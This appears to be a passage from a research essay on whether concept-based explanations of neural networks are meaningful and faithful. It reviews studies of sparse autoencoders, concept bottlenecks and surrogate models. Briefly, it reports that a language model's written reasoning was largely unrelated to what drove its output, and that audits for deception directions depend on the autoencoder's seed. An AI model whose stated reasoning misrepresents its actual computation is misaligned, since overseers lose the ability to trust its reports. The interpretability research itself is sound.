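The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve the structure of language in this way, or even sharpen it, but they don't determine which effect matters more.

One simple measure did tell the networks apart. Let $p_t$ be the share of a direction's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its most activating passages. The entropy

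$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero if the direction responds to only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, so their directions mostly responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study of chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. A fork by a knight depends on the position of several pieces, so a direction for a single token wouldn't capture it.

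Defenders of autoencoders can reply that the directions found in a random network are not meaningless. If a direction responds only to "lion", then "lion" describes well what activates it. On a causal theory, the direction may well represent lions, or at least the word. On a teleological theory it represents nothing, because no training process selected it for any effect. This reply defends the descriptions well, but defenders who rely on it give up the claim that the direction reveals something the network has learned, which researchers usually want to make.

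### Training the autoencoder again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the network and the data the same and changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. They paired the directions from two runs to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a direction as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Two runs with about 32,000 directions shared 42% of them in a small Pythia model, and two runs with 131,000 directions shared 30% in Meta's Llama 3 8B.

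In the Pythia model, about 35% of the directions found in one run were still missing from all eight other runs. If every direction had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Autoencoders therefore seem to find some directions repeatedly, while many others depend on the starting point.

How much the runs disagree also depends on the method. Runs were more similar with longer training and less similar with larger autoencoders. Older designs that penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active directions were more stable. Earlier studies of these designs had found more than 90% overlap in a small model.

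Directions that appear in only one run often have good descriptions. One, described as "definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", scored 0.91, while its closest counterpart in another run responded to punctuation and had a poor description. Directions shared across runs still score higher on average. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

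A direction can be meaningful without being unique, just as a map of counties and a map of river basins can both describe something real about a country. Seed dependence is a bigger problem for conclusions that a concept is absent. If an auditor finds no direction for deception in one autoencoder, another trained on the same network might contain one. A direction that appears in several runs is less likely to be an accident of initialisation, but the runs can still share a mistaken unit because they are all trained on data with the same correlations.

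### Known concepts that occur together

To test whether autoencoders separate concepts that tend to occur together, researchers need texts in which they control how often those concepts co-occur. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could then make positive sentiment more or less common in sentences about science. They compared several kinds of autoencoder with supervised probes on activations from Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model.

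Until the correlation reached 0.9, the probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did, usually by a wide margin. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for. Most of the autoencoders' directions were sensitive to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many directions, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. If ten directions together represent "positive sentiment", giving that name to the strongest one overstates how much of the concept it covers.

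They then steered the model with the best direction for each concept and used probes on the last layer to measure what changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the unintended changes to the other concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation, so the unintended changes usually added up to more than the intended one. Because the sum covers several concepts, a selectivity of 0.3 can still mean that the intended concept changed about twice as much as the others did on average. The experiment set each direction to five times its highest normal activation, and gentler steering might have had fewer side effects.

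When Mueller and colleagues steered two directions at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the directions don't interfere with each other. But each direction affects several concepts by itself. A direction that looks specific judging by the passages that activate it can be much less specific when researchers steer it.

### Comparing discovered concepts with labelled ones

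In photographs, nobody can plant the concepts in this way, but researchers can use human labels as a partial reference. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare an autoencoder with a concept bottleneck model trained on the same network. Both have a list of directions $D_1, \ldots, D_c$ and combine them with weights that are never negative. All the vectors that can be built in this way form a cone:

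$$\mathcal{C}_D = \Big\{ \sum_i \alpha_i D_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

If the autoencoder has found the labelled concepts, among others, its cone should contain the bottleneck's directions. To check this, Rocchi and colleagues approximate each bottleneck direction $v_i$ by a combination $\hat{v}_i$ of a few autoencoder directions with non-negative weights. Coverage is the share of the total squared length that these approximations capture:

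$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat{v}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

They also measure how well a linear formula predicts the bottleneck's concept scores from the autoencoder's activity ($R^2$), and how strongly each autoencoder direction correlates with its most similar bottleneck concepts. They then ran the same measures on an untrained autoencoder with random weights. These are the results for two of their six combinations of images and networks:

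| | Coverage | $R^2$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Everyday photographs, random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Birds, trained | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.092 |
| Birds, random | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.092 |

The random autoencoder scores far better on coverage than the trained one because its directions are spread out, while trained directions concentrate where the activations are. Spread-out directions can "cover" any concept, much as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can be combined with non-negative weights to reach every point in the plane. The trained autoencoder does better on the other measures, clearly for everyday photographs but only slightly for these birds. An $R^2$ of 0.81 should be judged against the 0.71 that random weights reach.

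Rocchi and colleagues warn that no single measure is enough, but they count high coverage in favour of two autoencoder designs. On the birds in the table, one of these designs has a coverage of 0.58, lower than the random autoencoder's. Its better $R^2$ and correlation are stronger reasons to prefer it.

The bottleneck is also an imperfect reference. It was trained jointly, so its scores may leak information, and an autoencoder could match them by reproducing the leak. Leakage is less likely to explain the results because other bottleneck designs led to similar conclusions. A low match does not necessarily mean the autoencoder failed, since it may have found concepts that nobody labelled.

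### What a score has to beat

A score is evidence that a direction has a certain meaning only to the extent that it exceeds what the same procedure gives for directions without that meaning. Which directions to compare it with depends on the claim:

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| A description fits what activates the direction | Directions with random encoder weights in the same network |
| The direction is active whenever the description fits | New passages of the same kind, including ones that fail to activate it |
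| The network learned the concept in training | Directions from the same network with random weights |
| The direction doesn't depend on one run of the method | Autoencoders trained from other seeds |
| The direction is separate from a related concept | Texts in which the two vary independently, with a supervised probe as the standard to match |
| The direction matches a concept that people have labelled | A random autoencoder of the same size |

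Most published comparisons use averages, but an explanation usually relies on one direction. A description score of 0.7 is well above guessing, yet about 30% of the directions with frozen random encoders scored higher. A direction would need a score that very few random ones reach to be persuasive on its own.

The comparison also has to account for the search that found the direction. If a researcher searches 73,728 directions for the one that best predicts positive sentiment, she should compare it with the best of 73,728 random directions on the same texts, not with a typical random direction. She should then measure both on texts that weren't used to choose them, because the best score in a large search is usually due partly to luck.

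## When a meaningful concept fails to explain the prediction

A direction can beat all of these comparisons and still play no part in a particular prediction. Suppose a network that grades photographs of the retina has a state that stands for aneurysms, and the doctor who reads "because of the aneurysms" means the same thing by the word. The explanation can still fail in two ways. The network may base the grade on the brightness of the picture rather than on its aneurysm state, in which case a correct explanation exists in ordinary words but the method has given a different one. Or the network may rely on a pattern in the smallest blood vessels that predicts the disease well but that no doctor has ever noticed, so no list of ordinary words contains the correct explanation.

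### Faithfulness and completeness

An explanation that cites a state the network doesn't use is unfaithful, because it doesn't reflect what the prediction depends on. A set of concepts is complete if their scores are enough to recover the model's output. An explanation can be complete without being faithful, or faithful without being complete. Suppose the network grades photographs only by brightness, and the dark ones happen to be the ones with aneurysms. The aneurysm score is then enough to recover the grade, so the concept is complete, but an explanation that cites aneurysms is unfaithful. If the network instead uses aneurysms along with a dozen other signs, an explanation that cites only aneurysms is faithful to part of what the network uses, but incomplete.

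To measure either property, researchers often build a substitute model, or surrogate, that receives only the explanation and has to reproduce the original output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define the lack of faithfulness as

$$\int d\big(\phi(x),\, s(E(x))\big)\, dx$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, $E(x)$ is the explanation, $s$ is the substitute and $d$ measures the difference. In practice they average over test pictures. Completeness scores are similar. ConceptSHAP, a method from 2020 for discovering concepts, uses

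$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the substitute} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

Strictly speaking, both formulas measure completeness. In the brightness example, a substitute can reproduce every grade from the aneurysm score even though the network never uses that score. A large error is more informative than a small one because it shows that the concepts, combined in this way, don't account for the output. Showing that the network uses a concept, as Harding's criterion requires, involves changing the concept and checking the effect on the output.

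To test this, many studies delete the most important concepts, by painting over them in the picture or setting their scores to zero, and count how many predictions change. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete one concept completely without disturbing others. The result may also be unlike anything in the training data, and networks behave unpredictably on such inputs. These are good reasons to distrust crude deletions, but by leaving deletion out of their comparison, Kumar and Ahuja also exclude the kind of test that could have caught the problem in the brightness example.

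### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja want the substitute to be simple, because it represents the reasoning that a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should also use everything in the explanation and reproduce the scores of all classes, not just the winner's. The methods they study give each class $i$ a few concept directions $V_i$ and an importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ for each direction. If $h$ is the activation vector in the network's last layer and $P_k(h; V_i)$ is the score of the $k$-th concept, their substitute computes

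$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P_k(h; V_i)$$

An ordinary classifier computes its class scores as weighted sums of the activations in its last layer, so a perfect explanation in the form of a weighted sum exists.

They tested this measure and two older ones on explanations whose quality they knew in advance, much as researchers use null baselines for sparse autoencoders. The perfect explanation copied the classifier's weights. Another kept the perfect explanation's directions but had random importances, and the worst had random directions and random importances. The table shows how often the substitute and the network chose the same class.

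| Substitute | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on the concept scores (ConceptSHAP) | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Reconstruction of the activations (ICE) | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Weighted sum | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's measure rates the random explanation far higher than the perfect one. Training presumably went wrong in the perfect case, but the random explanation's 97.6% is a problem by itself, because it means a trainable substitute can learn to predict the output from meaningless scores. ICE's measure ignores the importances, so it can't detect wrong ones.

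Random importances hardly change how often the weighted sum predicts the same class as the model, so Kumar and Ahuja also compare the probabilities of all classes. Their error is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and at most 1. It rises from 0 to 0.862 with random importances and to 0.883 when everything is random. An explanation that matches the model's class 97.5% of the time therefore has almost as large an error as one that matches it 1.3% of the time.

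The likely reason is scale. Suppose the network scores "zebra" at 10 and 99 other classes at 0, which gives "zebra" a probability of 99.6%. If a substitute produces a fifth of each score, "zebra" still wins, but its probability is only 7%, and the error is 0.93. This affects the benchmark that Kumar and Ahuja ran on seven methods, with five concepts per class and a network that classifies photographs of objects:

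| Method | Same class chosen | Probability error | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Some of the probability error may arise only because a method's importances are on the wrong scale for this sum. But rescaling the scores doesn't change their rank correlation, and the highest correlation is only 0.37. One cause, they say, is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, which makes the scores for all other classes unreliable. A user who wants to know why the network answered "zebra" and not "horse" needs the horse score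 to be right too, even if "because it is striped" is meant to explain only the zebra score.

Longer explanations don't reliably explain the prediction better. Four of the methods improved only slightly, or got worse on at least one measure, when they could use more concepts. The benchmark covers only the last layer, because the output isn't a weighted sum of the activations in earlier layers.

### Random concepts that predict almost as well

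Post-hoc concept bottleneck models keep an existing network fixed, compute concept scores from its activations and train a new inference layer on those scores. People then use the resulting model in place of the original. Developers often report accuracy close to the original network's as a sign of success. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the named concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy approached the original network's as they added more random directions. Models with named concepts did only marginally better than models of the same size with random directions.

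Random scores work because they preserve the activations. From $x + 2y = 5$ and $3x - y = 1$ anyone can work out that $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, although neither sum means anything in particular. Similarly, if the activations depend on only $m$ underlying numbers $z$, so that $a = Uz$, then $m$ or more random scores $c = Pa$ are normally enough to recover them:

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves such systems of equations. The new inference layer can recover the activations in this way and then do whatever the old classifier did. Completeness is therefore weak evidence that an explanation means anything, at least when the list of concepts is long and the inference layer is free to adapt.

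Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" for concept scores that recover the intended concepts on the task's own pictures, a meaning closer to alignment. One of their experiments is also relevant to dependence. They used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. After training, they replaced the learned inference layer with the correct rule, which gives the right class whenever each score measures the concept it is named after.

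| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, task's own pictures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 (a vision model) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
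| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned layer is almost perfect in every row. In the last row, the correct rule does little better than guessing, which would give 0.03. That model's prediction depends on the score called "red", but not in the way it should depend on redness. A user who reads "red, striped and square, therefore a red striped square" is following a rule that the model doesn't use.

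Concept accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem, since it is higher for Grounding DINO than for CLIP. Most of the concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector can often be right by marking a concept absent, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO had trouble marking concepts present. The random errors did almost no damage because they cancel out in training, but systematic ones, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, teach the model the wrong concept. The 0.04 in the last row may not be typical, because the detector learned from natural photographs and had to label geometric shapes on a white background.

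### Changes that leave every concept fixed

Instead of rebuilding the output from the concepts, one can look for changes in the output that the concepts don't account for. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues require a model's concepts to move in the same direction as the user's (Symmetry I). Their Symmetry II adds that whatever leaves all the concepts fixed must also leave the output fixed. If a model recognises apples by "round" and "small", turning an apple upside down changes neither concept, so it must not change the prediction. For a model $f$ with concept scores $c$, the condition is

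$$f(g.z) = f(z) \quad \text{for every transformation } g \text{ near } z \text{ with } c(g.z) = c(z)$$

Nobody can try every such transformation, so they use derivatives. The gradient of a score is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the output depends only on the concepts, its gradient must be a combination of theirs. Let the columns of $Q_c$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of the concepts, and let $Q_f$ do the same for the $r$ independent gradients of the outputs. The violation is

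$$1 - \frac{\|Q_c^\top Q_f\|_F^2}{r}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In the layer with one neuron for stripes and one for contrast, suppose the zebra score is $a$ times the first plus $b$ times the second, and the only named concept is "striped". The violation is then $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$. It is 0 if the network ignores contrast, 0.5 if it weighs both equally, and 1 if it uses contrast alone.

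Barbiero and colleagues first applied this to chains of reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model writes along with its answer. They prompted Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, for predictions with such explanations and found violations above 0.8. They conclude that what the model uses to generate the next token is largely independent of the explanation's content.

They then examined Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of concepts, about 33,000 learned with human supervision and 101,000 without it. They left out the unsupervised concepts, kept only the most active supervised ones, and measured the violation. It fell below 0.1 with about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the supervised ones, which they acknowledge is still too many for a person to inspect. When they let the model use only its 16 most active concepts, its output depended on exactly those, but its predictions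 got worse.

### What a gradient can and cannot show

This test is useful because it covers all directions at once, including ones nobody has thought of. A high violation indicates that the output depends on something outside the vocabulary, even if nobody can identify it.

The numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, 50 random directions would give a violation of about 0.99, so 0.8 could mean more overlap than chance. The comparison is more favourable for Steerling-8B because 500 random directions would cover only an eighth of such a layer. But Steerling-8B is designed to compute its predictions from its concept layer, and leaving out the unsupervised concepts removes the most obvious alternative to the supervised ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how few supervised concepts are enough than of how much the complete model depends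 on them.

The result for written reasoning has another problem. Each step a model writes becomes part of its input and can affect its answer, but an ordinary derivative can't measure this effect because choosing a word is a discrete event. Editing a step and checking whether the answer changes would test the effect more directly.

Derivatives also describe only small changes. If a network outputs "zebra" once stripes cover half the animal, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though the stripes determine the output. Barbiero and colleagues warn that satisfying the condition at one point does not guarantee that it holds far away. In a small experiment, a network they trained to satisfy the condition at one point satisfied it only near that point, while a network whose output was built from the concepts satisfied it everywhere.

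They also suggest that if the condition holds everywhere, people can steer the model through its concepts for all inputs, but this doesn't quite follow. Let $z$ be how far an apple leans, negative to the left and positive to the right. Suppose the concept "leaning" has the score $z^2$ and the output is $z^3$. Both derivatives are zero only at $z = 0$, so the violation is zero for every apple. Yet apples at $z = 2$ and $z = -2$ have the same concept score, 4, and different outputs, 8 and −8. The concept score therefore doesn't determine the output, and the gradients don't show this.

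### When nobody has the concept

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks may succeed in science because they use features that no researcher has a concept for. He doubts that current networks have concepts in the full sense. He thinks they have functional concept proxies, which play the same causal roles as concepts across a certain set of tasks but not in some task outside it. For example, Bau and colleagues found units for trees in a network that generates pictures, and switching off more of them produced pictures with fewer trees. The same network also had units that put greyish-violet smudges into its pictures. No person would connect beds with smudges, so Boge infers that the network had learned correlations between pixels rather than a concept of beds.

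Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks relying on features that fail on new data. In the Actually Smart Hans Problem, the features still work on new data and the network predicts better than people can, but nobody understands how. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, may be an example. In a 2020 competition, it matched two thirds of the test structures to within experimental accuracy. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, who said AlphaFold2 had improved prediction without directly improving understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

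His main evidence comes from physics. Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict a pendulum's position from its past positions and found that one unit tracked the damping constant and another the spring constant, although they hadn't given the network either constant. Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a new particle in simulated collisions, then reweighted the data so that the network could no longer use the particle's mass to detect it. In one simulation, the network's performance fell to chance. In another, it stayed slightly above chance until they also removed information about the angles at which electrons and positrons scatter.

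Physicists could recognise the concept in each of these experiments because they already had it. The evidence for features without a name is therefore indirect: networks find useful variables without help, and people may not have found all of those variables already. Chang and colleagues' method could be used to look for such features. After they removed the mass, the network's remaining success indicated that it was using something else. If researchers remove every variable they can name and the network still does better than chance, it may have found a variable they can't name. It may also be exploiting a flaw in the simulation, which Boge notes is a common source of false patterns.

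His definition is slightly awkward for these cases, because if no thinker has the concept, there is no actual role for the state to copy, only the role the concept would play if somebody had it. In practice, a doctor can't follow an explanation that depends on an unnamed vessel pattern, whether the network has a concept of the pattern or only a proxy for one.

### A missing concept that disturbs the others

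An unnamed concept may become apparent through its effects on named ones. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances to the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to rise whenever the other falls, but if she descends into the ocean, both fall. Because she lacks the concept of depth, her two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other. They are consistent, and only her expectation was wrong, because descending can shorten both distances while moving along the surface shortens one and lengthens the other.

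To detect such cases, they train three models on the same activations: a bottleneck with the known concepts, a sparse autoencoder, and an ordinary classifier with one hidden layer. Every known concept and every autoencoder direction is then a vector. They compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ by

$$S(u,v) = \frac{u^\top F v}{\sqrt{u^\top F u}\,\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

where $F$ is the average of $p(1-p)\,g g^\top$ over inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. Here $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to "yes", and $g$ is the gradient of its score. This gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction. Two known concepts $q_1$ and $q_2$ are frustrated by an autoencoder direction $d$ if $S(q_1,q_2)$ and the product $S(q_1,d)\,S(q_2,d)$ have opposite signs. For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, which gives a minus. Both also fall with depth, and minus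 times minus is plus. The frustration of a pair is the largest size of that product among all the directions that frustrate it.

In 50 pairs of simulations, average frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one ($p = 0.005$), and comparing the vectors without $F$ didn't reveal the difference. Parisini and colleagues also tested two tasks with real data. To detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, they used positive and negative sentiment as known concepts and withheld the intensity of the sentiment. To distinguish gulls from terns, they withheld "solid wing pattern". When they added the missing concept to the bottleneck, the frustration between the other two concepts fell in both tasks.

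The evidence is weak. Both $p$-values are 0.0488, just under the usual threshold, and they come from ten rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training data. The withheld concepts also already had names, so the experiments don't show that the method can lead people to a new concept.

A less obvious weakness of the measure is that frustration is exactly zero if the classifier's gradient always points in the same direction, because every similarity is then 1 or −1 and the signs always agree. An ideal classifier behaves like this in the artificial data that Parisini and colleagues use for their main tests, because the label there depends on a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise. They still found significantly more frustration where the hidden concepts opposed the known ones. That difference must come from how their trained classifiers depart from the ideal, so its size may depend on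 how training happens to go.

### Teaching the concept

Suppose a test of this kind suggests that the retina network uses something unnamed, and researchers trace it to the pattern in the small vessels. They could name the pattern and teach it to doctors. Boge mentions an earlier example from science, the Rydberg formula, which described the spacing of spectral lines before anyone could explain it and later influenced Niels Bohr's model of the atom.

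Doctors can start with the photographs that most activate the state, but these will fit several patterns. It is a better sign of success if a doctor can judge new photographs, including edited ones, and her judgements rise and fall with the network's score. She may be able to learn the concept even if the pattern is too faint to see. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but people understand it because they know what produces it, what it does and how to detect it. The network only provides a way to detect the pattern, so medical research is needed to find out what produces it and what it does. Barbiero and colleagues also point out that a new version of a model may have an entirely different set of concepts, so this effort may not stay useful for long.

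### Approximating it with known concepts

Doctors could instead describe the pattern with words they already have, such as "narrow vessels with some haze". How well this works depends on how the unknown concept relates to the known ones. For data with normally distributed concepts and a label that depends on their weighted sum, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that any classifier can reach from the known concepts alone:

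$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

$T_1$ is the signal in the known concepts, $T_3$ is the part of the unknown signal that the known concepts can recover, and $T_4$ is the part of the unknown signal that they cannot recover. $T_2$ is positive if the recoverable part supports the known signal and negative if the two oppose each other. $\sigma^2$ is noise.

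In a noise-free example, one known and one unknown concept count equally towards the label. The unknown concept equals $\rho$ times the known one plus an independent part, and the known concept and the independent part each have variance 1. Then $T_1 = 1$, $T_2 = \rho$, $T_3 = \rho^2$ and $T_4 = 1$. The best accuracy using the known concept alone is 75% if the concepts are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), 81% if $\rho = 0.5$ and 65% if $\rho = -0.5$. Using both concepts would give 100%.

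The approximation also changes what the known concept appears to contribute. Its best weight becomes $1 + \rho$, so with $\rho = -0.5$ it seems to matter half as much as it does, and with $\rho = -1.5$ it seems to count in the opposite direction. A doctor who reads that narrow vessels hardly matter would be wrong about any patient whose vessels narrow while the unnamed pattern stays the same. The explanation can mislead her about what would change the prediction even when the prediction is the best available.

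### Reporting a remainder

The third option is to say that the named concepts account for part of the prediction and that something else accounts for the rest. Several methods in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark already need such a remainder to make their sums come out right, but leave it out of the explanation that users see. Barbiero and colleagues build it into the model:

$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)$$

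The model combines $F$, which uses only the concepts, with $r$, which can use any available information. If both train together, $r$ may learn the easy patterns first and leave $F$ little to learn. To prevent this, $F$ is trained as though $r$ didn't exist, and $r$ learns only what $F$ misses. The complete model is also trained to respond to an edited concept just as $F$ alone would.

They tested this on small language models trained on simple stories, using 623 concepts. The model without a remainder had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next tokens, so a tenfold increase means the concepts alone missed more than 3.3 bits of information per token. Adding an unrestricted remainder closed most of the gap, but it cut the effect of editing a concept to about a third of what it was without a remainder. With the protected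 remainder, edits had about twice the effect they had with the unrestricted one, and perplexity was the lowest of the four concept-based models.

Barbiero and colleagues present this as matching ordinary models without compromising interpretability. That is true of $F$, but the full model can change its output while every concept stays fixed, so it violates Symmetry II. Since the remainder supplies those 3.3 bits, much of what makes the model fluent is still unexplained.

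Reporting how much of the prediction the named signs leave unexplained is honest, and it helps a doctor judge how far to rely on those signs, but it doesn't show her what the unexplained part consists of. In the retina network, it could be the unnamed vessel pattern, which may be a medical discovery, or the picture's brightness, which may only reflect the clinic's camera. Photographs from clinics with other cameras would help distinguish them, because the vessel pattern should still predict the disease there and the brightness probably wouldn't.
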